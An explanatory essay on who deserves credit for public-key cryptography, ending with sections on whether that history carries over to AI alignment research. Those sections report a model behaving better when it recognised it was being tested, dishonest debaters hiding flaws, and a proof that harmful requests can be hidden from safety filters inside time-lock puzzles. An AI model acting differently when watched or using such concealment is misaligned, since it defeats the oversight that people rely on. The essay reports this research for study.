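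Another Google system, Cogentic, produced a claimed proof about factoring times the same month. The usual estimate of the number field sieve's running time rests on unproved assumptions, and the best proven guarantee, published by Lenstra and Pomerance in 1992, was for a slower kind of method. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Cogentic proved a guarantee that grows in the same way as the number field sieve's estimate. Independent mathematicians still had to check the proof. Even if it is correct, it does not threaten RSA. The constant in the new formula is over 100, compared with 1 in Lenstra and Pomerance's, so leaving out the smaller terms, the new guarantee is better only for numbers of more than ten trillion digits.

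Late in November a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor on ordinary computers. It started when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that several sources had told him about important results in cryptography. Rzeczpospolita reports that he did not know the details, or whether the results broke a system or proved something about its security. By early December no company had published evidence of such a method. Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026) attributes some of the excitement to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude. Such a proof would be the greatest advance in Hardy's field since his death, but knowing how the primes are distributed does not reveal which two primes were multiplied to produce a given number.

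The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought the timing was fortunate because cryptographers are choosing new systems now. If AI systems are good at finding weaknesses, they can find them before everyone depends on the replacements. His argument assumes that some of the hard problems will withstand attack. SIDH is an encouraging precedent, since Castryck and Decru broke it before NIST had standardised it.

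### Koblitz's complaint

Not everyone welcomed the closer relations between mathematics and cryptography. Koblitz (2007), an inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, drew on his own experience in *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography*. Financial Cryptography's *The Uneasy Ride on the Cryptography Bandwaggon* (2007) picks out two of his complaints, that cryptographers misled people by calling systems "provably secure" and that mathematicians had distorted their grant proposals to appeal to funders such as the NSA.

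The first complaint drew angry replies from theoretical computer scientists. Oded Goldreich, in his *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, accused Koblitz of concluding from a few flawed proofs that proofs are useless, rather than that people should check them carefully. Wigderson, in his own letter, called the charges baseless and defended the field under its usual name, the foundations of cryptography. Boaz Barak's letter compared proofs of security with proofs in calculus, which nobody accuses of giving false confidence.

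Goldreich is right that an error in one proof is no argument against proving things, but the comparison with calculus misses part of what worries people about the phrase "provably secure". A proof of security usually shows that breaking a system is as hard as solving some other problem, for an attacker with specified powers. Even with a flawless proof, the system can fail because the other problem turns out to be easy, as it did for SIDH, or because a real attacker has powers that the proof left out. A customer may not know that. Schneier (2007), in *Mathematicians vs. Cryptographers*, called the essay a rant but agreed that cryptographers used the phrase too often. He added that cryptographers from computer science are less rigorous than the mathematicians and tend to produce more practical systems.

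Koblitz also complains, in the abstract of his talk *Stormy Marriage*, that in the 1990s some mathematicians used a connection with cryptography, "real or imagined", to get more support and funding. If he is right, some of the number theory that cryptography appears to have prompted was work that mathematicians wanted to do anyway. A grant proposal that mentions cryptography is therefore weak evidence that a need for security led to the research.

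## How much of the credit belongs to each kind of research

To divide the credit for public-key cryptography, one can count the contributions of each kind of research, ask what would have happened without each, or split the value by a formula. These methods are better guides than grant proposals, but they give different answers because each depends on choices that can't be settled from the history.

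### Counting the contributions

The table lists fourteen contributions. A contribution counts as "needed" if nobody could have built a practical version of the system without it. Cocks, working at GCHQ, found his version of RSA without Diffie's radar and password techniques, complexity theory or the new primality tests, so none of these was needed, although all of them helped the Americans.

| Contribution | Date | Chief motive | Who paid | Needed for |
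|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's algorithm | about 300 BC | Unknown | Unknown | RSA |
| Repeated squaring | about 200 BC | Unclear (study of verse metres) | Unknown | Both |
| Chinese remainder theorem | 3rd–13th century | Mixed (puzzles and the calendar) | Unknown | Neither |
| Fermat's little theorem | 1640 | Curiosity | Fermat himself | RSA |
| Euler's theorem | 1763 | Curiosity | Royal academies | Neither |
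| Theory of primitive roots | 1801 | Curiosity | Duke of Brunswick | Diffie–Hellman |
| Prime number theorem | 1896 | Curiosity | Universities | Neither |
| Electronic computers | from the 1940s | Mission | Armed forces, companies | Both |
| Radar challenges and password protection | 1950s–1960s | Mission | US Air Force, Cambridge University | Neither |
| Complexity theory | 1960s–1970s | Mixed | Universities, companies | Neither |
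| Posing the problem | 1970–1975 | Mission, except for Merkle | British government, Stanford | Both |
| New primality tests | 1975–1977 | Mixed | Universities | Neither |
| The key exchange itself | 1974–1976 | Mission | British government, National Science Foundation | Diffie–Hellman |
| The RSA function itself | 1973–1977 | Mission | British government, National Science Foundation, US Navy | RSA |

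Of the fourteen contributions, four came from curiosity, five from a mission, and five from mixed or unclear motives. Six remain after excluding the two systems themselves and the contributions that neither system needed. Curiosity and missions each account for two of these six, and the motives for the other two are unclear.

The count depends on how the list is drawn up. Euler's theorem generalises Fermat's, so the two could be treated as one entry, which would lower the total for curiosity-driven research by one. Listing each generation of computers separately would add several entries to the total for mission-driven research. Counting also gives Fermat's theorem, which RSA needs, the same weight as the prime number theorem, which is used only to estimate how long a search for primes will take.

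### Who paid

The funders of the 1970s work are easier to identify. Diffie and Hellman acknowledged partial support from the National Science Foundation (NSF) under grant ENG 10173. Rivest and his two colleagues named NSF grant MCS76-14294 and Office of Naval Research grant N00014-67-A-0204-0063. If the 76 and 67 in those numbers give the year, as is usual, the NSF grant dates from the 1976 fiscal year and the Navy's agreement from 1967. Diffie and Hellman's paper reached MIT only in the autumn of 1976, so neither agency is likely to have had public-key cryptography in mind. They were probably funding computer science in general, and Rivest and his colleagues chose to spend several months of that support on a problem they had just read about.

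The NSA also offered to support two of RSA's inventors, but only in 1980, three years after they had found it. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the dispute that followed. Its origins went back to 1975, when an NSF grant holder asked whether the NSA alone had legal authority to fund cryptography. NSF's lawyers found no basis for thinking it did. In May 1977 two NSA officials visited NSF, and a programme officer agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review but said NSF would not accept a recommendation against funding without reasons.

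In July and August 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had concluded that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men contact the agency about support. NSF funded them anyway. It approved Adleman's grant that December, on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and delay publishing them for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to this wording for Rivest, partly because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. NSF and MIT agreed on new wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

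The NSA therefore did not pay for RSA, and its offer is not evidence that intelligence money produced public-key cryptography. Meanwhile, other officials were making open research harder. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida of the University of Wisconsin to keep an encryption device secret, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June, after protests. If we assign credit only by who funded the research, the US government gets credit for its grants but loses none for obstructing open research.

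### How far back to look

In the 1960s the US Defense Department tried to count contributions on a much larger scale, in a study called Project Hindsight. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers twenty pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. For each one, teams of specialists looked for science or technology that its predecessor had lacked, then traced each novelty back to the people who first had the idea and tested it. They documented 710 of these "events" and estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many.

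Chalmers Sherwin, who oversaw the project, and Raymond Isenson, who directed it, published its main result in *Science* in 1967. A recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 per cent of the events. Only 0.3 per cent, about two of the 710, came from undirected science, meaning research not aimed at a problem someone else had set.

This angered many scientists, who pointed out that the teams had traced only work done since the Second World War. NSF then commissioned a study of its own from the Illinois Institute of Technology, called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). Its researchers examined five innovations:

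- the contraceptive pill
- the video tape recorder
- the electron microscope
- the magnetic materials in early computer memories
- matrix isolation, a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas

*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* traced the research behind several innovations, in some cases back to the 1850s. About 70 per cent of the events it identified were research with no practical aim, and such research peaked twenty to thirty years before the innovation it contributed to.

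Each agency had an interest in its study's answer, since the Defense Department mostly funded mission-driven research and NSF mostly funded curiosity-driven research. The two studies also classified research differently and looked at different kinds of invention. But the time limit alone can change the result, as the table of fourteen contributions shows. A cut-off at the Second World War, like Hindsight's, removes every classical theorem and leaves seven entries, of which five are mission-driven and two are mixed. A search that goes back about a century, as the longest searches in TRACES did, adds only the prime number theorem, which neither system needs. The search has to go back 337 years to include Fermat's little theorem.

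Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over fifty years or more. They thought this science mostly enters technology in compressed form, as established theory or as the contents of textbooks, handbooks and university courses. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering gave the laws of Kepler and Newton and Maxwell's equations as examples of what engineers learn as undergraduates and then use. Number theory reached MIT in the same way, through an introductory textbook. Investigators who trace inventions from one event to the next will miss most of this influence, because they can't assign a textbook to a particular event.

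The TRACES researchers also found cases in which a mission prompted later research that had no mission, and some of that research proved crucial to the innovation. Number-theoretic research on factoring after 1977 has a similar history, so the two kinds of research are not always separate.

### Without the number theory

Suppose nobody had developed the number theory behind Diffie–Hellman and RSA. Cryptographers would still have had Merkle's puzzles, which give users only a modest advantage, and his knapsack system, which Shamir broke in 1982. They might also have had a system that Robert McEliece of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California published in 1978. It uses error-correcting codes:

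1. Alice picks a code for which she knows a fast way to correct errors. She scrambles it and publishes the scrambled version as a large table of binary digits.
2. Bob uses the table to turn a message of 524 digits into one of 1,024 digits. He then deliberately changes 50 of them and sends the result.
3. Alice undoes the scrambling, corrects the 50 errors and reads the message.

The code looks random to an eavesdropper, and nobody knows a fast way to correct that many errors in a random code. Cryptographers later found McEliece's original sizes too small to be safe, but nobody has broken the basic design. Its drawback, especially in 1978 when computer memory was expensive, is that the table takes up 536,576 bits (524 × 1,024), compared with about 660 bits for a 200-digit RSA modulus.

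McEliece's system shows that cryptographers had an alternative to the number theory of Fermat and Euler for encryption, but not that they could have done without pure mathematics. The codes he used depend on finite fields, which mathematicians had studied since the early nineteenth century.

Digital signatures would have been the easier part of public-key cryptography to develop without number theory. Lamport's method needs none, though each of his keys can sign only one message. In 1979 Merkle found a way to manage many such keys using a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short output and is hard to reverse. Suppose Alice makes 2^20 one-time keys, about a million. She hashes their public parts, then hashes the results in pairs until only one value remains, which she publishes. To sign a message, she uses up one key and supplies the twenty hashes that connect it to the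 published value. In 1990 John Rompel proved that any one-way function is enough to build digital signatures. NIST approved a signature system of Merkle's kind in August 2024.

Key exchange is harder to replace, and Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich gave a reason in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-Way Permutations* (1989). They imagined a black box that anyone can use, which returns an unpredictable number for each number put in. The only way to find the input for a given output is to try inputs until that output appears. The box is an ideal one-way function, but its outputs have no useful relation to one another. Alice and Bob can therefore get a common secret from it only if they both happen to try the same input, as in Merkle's first scheme.

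Suppose that Alice and Bob each consult the box n times, and that the eavesdropper finds every other kind of calculation easy. Impagliazzo and Rudich proved that she can find the secret by consulting the box about n^6 times, using their messages to work out which inputs they are likely to have in common. Barak and Mahmoody later reduced this to about n^2. Under both results, her work grows only as a fixed power of theirs. With Diffie–Hellman her work seems to grow much faster, because g^a and g^b are related in a way that Alice and Bob can use and she apparently can't.

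A function that only scrambles is therefore enough for signatures, but a good key exchange probably needs a function with some mathematical structure. The proof covers only methods that treat the function as a black box, so a method that used the inner workings of a particular function might avoid this limit. The proof also doesn't show that the structure has to come from number theory. Codes and lattices have structure too, although cryptographers began building encryption on lattices only in the 1990s.

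In 1988 Diffie wrote that all the public-key systems that then seemed practical and secure were closely related, and that the search for different ones had met "with little success". Without number theory, people would probably still have had signatures, and encryption with very large keys. A compact key exchange might have arrived ten or twenty years later than it did.

### Without the mission

The theorems alone might not have led to public-key cryptography if nobody had needed to distribute keys or sign contracts over a network. Euler's theorem had been in print for more than two centuries when Cocks used it in 1973, and nobody is known to have built a public-key cipher from it before him. Most of that delay proves little, because there were no computers. The quarter-century before 1973 is a fairer test. Programmers were using primitive roots to generate random numbers, and number theorists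 were using computers to factor, but none of them is known to have based a cipher on the difficulty of factoring until Cocks heard Ellis's question.

People in a secret agency may have invented public-key cryptography without telling anyone, and a number theorist working for fun might have stumbled on the idea in the 1980s. Still, the theorems alone produced no such system for a long time. Having a practical mission was not enough at first either, since GCHQ spent three years looking for a workable method without success.

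### Whether cryptographers could have proved the theorems themselves

If cryptographers could have proved the old theorems whenever they needed them, they owed less to the people who proved them first. Fermat's little theorem has a short proof. Take p = 7 and multiply each of the numbers 1 to 6 by 2. The remainders modulo 7 are 2, 4, 6, 1, 3 and 5, which are the original numbers in a different order. Their product is therefore the same modulo 7:

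2^6 × (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6) ≡ 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 (mod 7).

Since 7 is prime, we can divide both sides by the numbers from 1 to 6, which leaves 2^6 ≡ 1. The same argument works for any prime p and any number that p does not divide. Anyone who printed a table of powers modulo 7 would notice that the sixth power of every number from 1 to 6 is 1. Rivest, Shamir or Adleman could surely have found the theorem and proved it within days.

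They would not have needed every theorem in the table either. Fermat's theorem, applied to each of the two primes separately, is enough to prove that RSA decryption works. Users of Diffie–Hellman must check that their g is suitable, but they can do that without Gauss's proof that every prime has a primitive root.

Without an existing field of number theory, cryptographers would have found it harder to know which theorems to look for. Every result Cocks used had already been published when Ellis blamed his lack of progress on his weak number theory. Cocks succeeded in an evening because he already knew the subject. Cryptographers who invented modular arithmetic for themselves in 1976 would also have had no record of earlier attempts at factoring, and so little reason to trust the system.

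The argument also fails for the more advanced mathematics that cryptographers used later. Nobody working to a deadline in 1985 could have produced the theory of elliptic curves, including Hasse's theorem and the Weil pairing. So curiosity-driven research deserves modest credit for the theorems behind RSA, which cryptographers could have replaced with little effort, and much more for those behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

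### Why percentages mislead

RSA needed both Fermat's theorem and someone looking for a trapdoor function. If credit is measured by what would be lost without each contribution, each seems to deserve 100 per cent, for a total of 200 per cent.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that avoids this. It credits each input with the value it adds when the inputs arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If neither number theory nor the mission is worth anything alone, whichever arrives second adds all the value. Each arrives second in half of the orders, so each gets 50 per cent of the credit.

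The division of credit changes if mission-directed research alone would have produced part of the value. Suppose, for illustration, that hash-based signatures and clumsy code-based encryption would have provided 30 per cent of the benefit.

| Order of arrival | Number theory adds | Mission adds |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory first | 0% | 100% |
| Mission first | 70% | 30% |
| Average | 35% | 65% |

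If the mission alone would have secured m per cent of the benefit, number theory gets (100 − m)/2 per cent of the credit. For example, if lattices and codes would eventually have supplied 80 per cent of the benefit, number theory's share falls to 10 per cent. Its share cannot exceed half, however deep the theorems are, because this formula assumes that theorems are worth nothing until someone has a use for them. If number theorists would have secured u per cent of the benefit without the mission, their share becomes (100 + u − m)/2 per cent.

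The shares also depend on how we divide the inputs. If we count computers, which were also necessary, as a third input, number theory's share falls from a half to a third. If we then split number theory into Euclid's algorithm and Fermat's theorem, both of which RSA needs, each of the four inputs gets a quarter and number theory's share returns to a half, although the history hasn't changed.

The Hindsight researchers had the same problem with weapons. They found that a better weapon usually came from combining many advances, none of which did much alone. They called the result "synergistic rather than cumulative", and said this made it hard to divide the value among the advances. The project also aimed to produce an index of the return on each research dollar. Specialists at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the RAND Corporation worked on it, but the department dropped the effort before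 they had produced a useful one.

### The mathematics that nobody has used

All these methods start from a success, so they don't show how often curiosity-driven mathematics becomes useful. The Hindsight teams chose research that they knew the armed forces had used, and the TRACES researchers chose five inventions that had worked. People tell the story of RSA because it also succeeded.

Leonard Dickson's *History of the Theory of Numbers*, published between 1919 and 1923, summarises the results of number theory in three volumes and about 1,600 pages. The theorems behind Diffie–Hellman and RSA take up parts of a few chapters in the first volume. Cryptographers and others have since used more of the subject, but nobody has worked out how much.

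Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones tried to measure such links for all of science in *The Dual Frontier* (2017). They used citations to connect 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research articles. An article that a patent cites is one step away from it, an article cited by that article is two steps away, and so on. About 80 per cent of the articles with at least one citation led to a patent, usually in two to four steps. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents.

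The figure of 80 per cent counts articles connected to a patent by a chain of citations. Authors cite work for many reasons, so these articles can include research that made no difference to the invention. The figure also leaves out every article that nobody cited, and many patents never become products. On the other hand, the method misses influence like Fermat's, since people who use his theorem rarely cite his letter of 1640. Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi have since collected citations from the body of patents as well as the front page. Their data record direct links more fully but still miss what inventors learned as students, which they don't cite.

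The share of pure mathematics that people eventually use is unknown. Even if it is small, pure mathematics could have paid for itself, because it is cheap and a few of its results have been very valuable, but one famous success is not enough to show that it has.

### One more grant in 1970

Even a large return on all past number theory would not show that more of it was worth funding. By 1970 anyone with access to a library could use Fermat's theorem for free, and Rivest could still have found it in a textbook if a university had closed its number theory group that year. RSA needed no theorem proved by a twentieth-century number theorist, so one more grant for pure number theory in 1970 would almost certainly not have contributed a theorem to it.

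Such a grant could also have paid to train someone like Cocks, who took his number theory to GCHQ, or supported work on a theorem that became useful later. Canfield, Erdős and Pomerance's 1983 result on smooth numbers, for example, almost immediately helped cryptographers estimate how safe RSA was. Kani's theorem on curves was twenty-five years old when it was first used to break a cryptosystem. The value of one more grant depends on how often such things happen, which we can't tell from the history of RSA.

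A long wait also reduces the value of a benefit to anyone who discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a benefit of £21,000 in 1977 was worth about £1 in 1640, when Fermat wrote his letter. At 1 per cent it was worth about £730. Even a patron who does not discount for time has to allow for the chance that nobody ever uses the theorem, or that someone else proves it first.

One more grant for open research in cryptography in 1970 looks much better. Very few people outside government worked on it, and a little money might have produced key exchange a year or two earlier. But we know this only because Diffie, Hellman and Merkle succeeded. A funder who asked Hellman's colleagues in 1970 would probably have heard that the NSA was too far ahead. A fair comparison would include the mission-driven projects that looked as promising in 1970 and came to nothing, and there is no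 list of those either.

### The total payoff

There seems to be no credible estimate of the total value of public-key cryptography. A writer for OpenMind observes that the costs of science are fairly easy to calculate but the benefits are extraordinarily hard to measure. Here even the costs are unclear, because they could include all the number theory since Euclid or only the part that proved useful.

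Van Oorschot cites a 2006 estimate that each Microsoft patch reached 300 million people through automatic updates, which rely on digital signatures. WhatsApp, which had between one and two billion users, turned on encryption in 2016. But he finds little noticeable effect on society in the decade after 1975, and dates the real change to March 1995, when the Netscape browser began to protect online purchases.

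Public-key cryptography deserves credit for only part of the value of online commerce, because people would have found some other way to protect it. One possible model is the European GSM mobile phone system, which used only shared keys. This worked because each operator could put a key on a SIM card before giving it to the customer. Banks and shops might have relied on similar arrangements, with a central company distributing the keys. Diffie accepted that key distribution centres and central registries of transactions could approximate secure communication and signatures, though with a great loss of privacy and convenience. The value of public-key cryptography is how much better off we are than we would have been with such arrangements, and nobody has measured that.

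In 2018 NIST published an estimate that the Advanced Encryption Standard, an ordinary cipher that replaced DES, had benefited the US economy by about $250 billion over twenty years. Economists extrapolated this figure from a survey of organisations, which had to guess what they would have done without the standard. Users of public-key cryptography would find such a guess much harder, because they would have to imagine a different internet.

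Estimates for whole research programmes can also change greatly with more data. In 1975 the consulting firm Chase Econometrics calculated that NASA's research spending returned 43 per cent a year. When the firm repeated the work in 1980 with updated data covering a longer period, it could not distinguish the effect on productivity from zero.

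## Whether the case carries over to AI alignment research

Some alignment research is about as far from practical use as number theory was in Hardy's day. Its defenders could cite public-key cryptography when someone asks how their work will make AI systems safer. Their argument would have three premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful tools came from research that had no theory of impact.
2. A demand for a theory of impact would have screened that research out.
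3. Alignment research is like cryptography in this respect.
4. So people who judge alignment research should relax the demand.

The claim about useful tools is true of the mathematics behind public-key cryptography. Fermat and Gauss had no application in mind, and cryptographers later needed Fermat's little theorem for RSA and primitive roots for Diffie–Hellman. The claim is false of the inventions themselves, because Hellman, Cocks and the MIT group were all trying to solve a problem that someone had already stated.

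Whether a demand for a theory of impact would have screened out the number theory depends on who makes it. Fermat paid for his own mathematics. Euler drew his salary from royal academies, which also gave him practical work on canals and ships, so he could have continued doing number theory in his spare time. Only a rule that every patron adopted, and that also covered work done in spare time, would have stopped them both. If an alignment funder rejects work because it lacks a theory of impact, a university mathematics department may still pay for it.

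### The inventors who had a theory of impact

Euler could not have named a practical use for his theorem, but Diffie, Merkle and Ellis could each say what would improve if they succeeded. Ellis wanted to save the armed forces the cost of delivering keys. Diffie wanted to let strangers talk privately and sign contracts over a network. Merkle wanted two machines to agree on a key while an enemy listened. All three still faced doubts, which came from a course teacher, a journal's referee, Hellman's colleagues and GCHQ's chief mathematician.

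A theory of impact includes at least two claims, that a result would be useful and that the research is likely to produce it. Doubters in the 1970s mostly questioned the second. Hellman's colleagues, for example, doubted that he could outdo the NSA, but not that private communication was worth having.

So assessors can make two different mistakes, and relaxing the demand corrects only one of them. It would have helped someone like Euler apply to a mission-driven funder, but not Merkle, who had already said what his method was for and needed a reader willing to take an unlikely claim seriously.

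Merkle's case also shows that a researcher motivated by curiosity can have a theory of impact. He seems to have picked his problem because it looked interesting, yet he could honestly explain its use. Curious researchers therefore don't always need to be exempt from explaining how their work could help.

Theories of impact are also easy to write. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* began as a critique of an article that listed many of them for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Such a list helps an assessor only once she has judged how likely each theory is to come true, a judgment the assessors of the 1970s got wrong.

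### Whether alignment has a specification

Diffie and Hellman's four requirements were exact enough that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman could always agree on when a function had failed.

Alignment researchers cannot specify their problem as a whole as exactly as Diffie and Hellman could specify theirs in 1976. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, an essay by a mathematician in the field, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, asked at a recent conference whether anyone's plan for alignment was waiting on the solution to a mathematical problem. The essay's answer is mostly no. Even a machine that could prove any theorem on request would not give the attendees a safe superintelligent system, because they don't know which theorems to ask for.

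The phrase "the goals their developers or users intend" makes the problem sound easier than it is. In the discussion of *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, one participant says that researchers have basically not addressed central questions such as "what are values", and compares the task to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece.

Alignment is also harder to test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the AI company Anthropic ran its alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0 per cent because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at the company suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Cryptographers can't prove that a cipher is secure either, but a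 cipher works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

The lack of a specification is a reason to doubt that the cryptography case carries over, but it is also a reason to support some abstract work. Ellis and Diffie had to turn a complaint about couriers into a mathematical question before Cocks or Rivest could answer it. If alignment researchers are still at that stage, making the question exact is among the most useful things they can do. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on logic and probability as work of this kind. Its researchers wanted to be less confused about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and did not expect to build a safe system out of their theorems. They had a theory, though a loose one, of how their work would help, which makes them more like Ellis than Euler.

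### Interactive proofs and debate

Like the cryptographers, alignment researchers have borrowed older theory, most thoroughly in work on how people could check the output of AI systems more capable than themselves.

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, later showed that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer takes. A natural way to apply this to AI alignment is to make a person the verifier and an AI system the prover.

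Shamir's method doesn't transfer directly, though. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that classical interactive proofs require a computation that someone has written out mathematically. Nobody can write out human judgement that way, so the verifier can only ask a person questions and use the answers. In 2025 other researchers proved that no single-prover proof system works for every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

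Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way round this in 2018. In their method, two AI systems argue, each attacks the weakest part of the other's case, and a person judges the small question they end on. In theory this works for the same large class of problems as Shamir's method, even when the judge is a person. But in 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw even the opposing debater can't find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

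Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate between two AI systems. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each, and the prover picks one of these estimates to challenge as wrong. The prover can reliably win with a correct argument only if small errors in the parts would not overturn the conclusion.

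In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found simpler rules with a stronger guarantee. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 of the papers meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of picking one she is wrong about. Alice then has to defend her claim about that paper by splitting it up in the same way, and after a few rounds a person judges a single question. If Alice had said that only 50 papers met both conditions, one error would have been enough to overturn the claim, and Bob could have won by showing that her argument was too sensitive to error.

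Three rounds with 99 parts each lead to 970,299 possible final questions. If Bob has at least a one in four chance of success in each round, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim in a single run. Over 293 runs, each with one human judgement, his chance of exposing it is about 99 per cent.

For rules other than majority vote, Bob calculates his chances with fractional block sensitivity, which theorists had already developed to study how many digits of an input a program must read. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better if the only way to use human judgement is to ask questions. Like Impagliazzo and Rudich's result about key exchange, this result means that further progress requires some structure inside the black box. Number theory supplied that structure for key exchange, but nobody knows whether human judgement has any that a protocol could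 use.

Chen and colleagues used only one prover, by assuming that the result would still hold if a few answers were wrong. The prover lists every question it would put to a person, with the answers, and commits to the list using a hash tree, which Merkle invented in 1979 for his signature scheme. The verifier then picks entries at random and asks a person whether the answers are right. If the result can tolerate 1 per cent of answers being wrong, 200 checks catch a list with more errors about 87 per cent of the time, and repeating the process raises that figure. A cryptographic protocol from 1992 checks that the conclusion follows from the list.

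All these guarantees concern idealised provers and judges. Some experiments have found that debate helps weaker AI judges check other models' answers. But Chen and colleagues list experiments on their protocols as future work, including tests of which real tasks tolerate errors. Their verifier also needs a description of the computation, so the method doesn't cover tasks that people don't know how to do themselves. The older theory gives researchers a precise account of when this kind of checking can and can't work.

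### Singular learning theory and filters

Algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, entered AI alignment research through singular learning theory. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory from about 2000, using a theorem about shapes that cross themselves or come to a sharp point. Heisuke Hironaka had proved the theorem in 1964 without machine learning in mind.

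The settings at which a neural network fits its data perfectly often form such a shape. For example, a model might predict y = abx, where training adjusts a and b and the right answer is always 0. Its error is proportional to (ab)², which is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. If the error were a² + b² instead, it would be zero at only one point. When a and b each range from 0 to 1, about 5.6 per cent of settings bring (ab)² below 0.0001, but only about 0.008 per cent bring a² + b² below it. Watanabe's theory measures how fast this share shrinks as the error threshold is lowered. Other things being equal, an idealised learner ends up in regions where the share shrinks slowly.

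Alignment researchers hope to predict what a model has really learned. In *Learning Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that a model can do well on its training data and still act unsafely in a different setting, so people who could measure what shapes learning might also be able to control it. So far researchers have mostly used Watanabe's measure to describe training, for example to identify the stages small language models go through. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, wrote only that the theory "could offer" an explanation of how models generalise.

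Cryptographic methods have produced a negative result for alignment research. Developers often put a filter in front of a model, a program that blocks harmful requests and uses less computation than the model. In 2025 Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no such filter can work. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which takes too long for the filter to solve but not for the model, and disguise the puzzle as an innocent prompt.

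The best-known time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, relies on Euler's theorem. The solver squares a number many times modulo a product of two secret primes. For example, squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024, which leaves a remainder of 171 when divided by 527. The puzzle's maker knows that φ(527) is 480, so she can replace the exponent 1,024 with 64, its remainder when divided by 480. With a large modulus and a billion squarings, this shortcut lets her finish almost at once, while everyone else has to do all the squarings.

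Ball and her colleagues proved a similar limit on filters for a model's output in one natural setting. They showed that such models can exist, not that present ones would open the puzzles. The result still gives developers a reason not to rely on outside filters alone.

In all three areas, researchers had to prove new theorems before they could apply the older mathematics to AI systems, whereas Rivest and his colleagues needed hardly any new ones. This is the main way the analogy fails with respect to how much of the needed mathematics already existed. The work on debate and filters draws on complexity theory and cryptography that is only decades old and often had a practical purpose. Only singular learning theory depends heavily on a theorem as remote from its use as Fermat's was.

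The supply of mathematics may soon matter less. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* predicts that AI systems will make proofs very easy to produce. It argues that yes-or-no answers to existing conjectures probably wouldn't help much, since the ideas for new conjectures come from working through the proofs. A system that could write a good textbook on any topic would help far more, but someone would still need a clearer statement of the alignment problem to know which textbook to ask for.

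### How long the wait may be

Many alignment researchers think they have a deadline, which number theorists did not have. A simple model of the wait assumes that people eventually use every result, and that each unused result has the same chance of being put to use every year. If the median wait is M years, the share of results in use within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/M).

| Median wait | In use within 10 years | In use within 100 years |
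|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 99.9% |
| 25 years (as long as Kani's theorem waited) | 24% | 94% |
| 100 years | 7% | 50% |
| 337 years (as long as Fermat's theorem waited) | 2% | 19% |

A result with a median wait of 100 years before it is used should count for about half as much as one with a median wait of ten years to someone who cares about the next century, and about a seventh as much to someone who thinks the important decisions will come within ten years. So the same history can justify patience in one field but not in another.

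The model is crude. The chance of finding a use for a result is not constant, since nobody could have encrypted anything with Fermat's theorem before there were computers. Many results are also never used, which lowers every figure in the table.

Researchers can also be much more confident that their field will produce something useful than that any one result will. If a hundred results each have a 7 per cent chance of proving useful within ten years, and the chances are independent, about seven will probably prove useful. The chance that none will is about one in a thousand. However, the uses may be small, and nobody knows in advance which results to keep.

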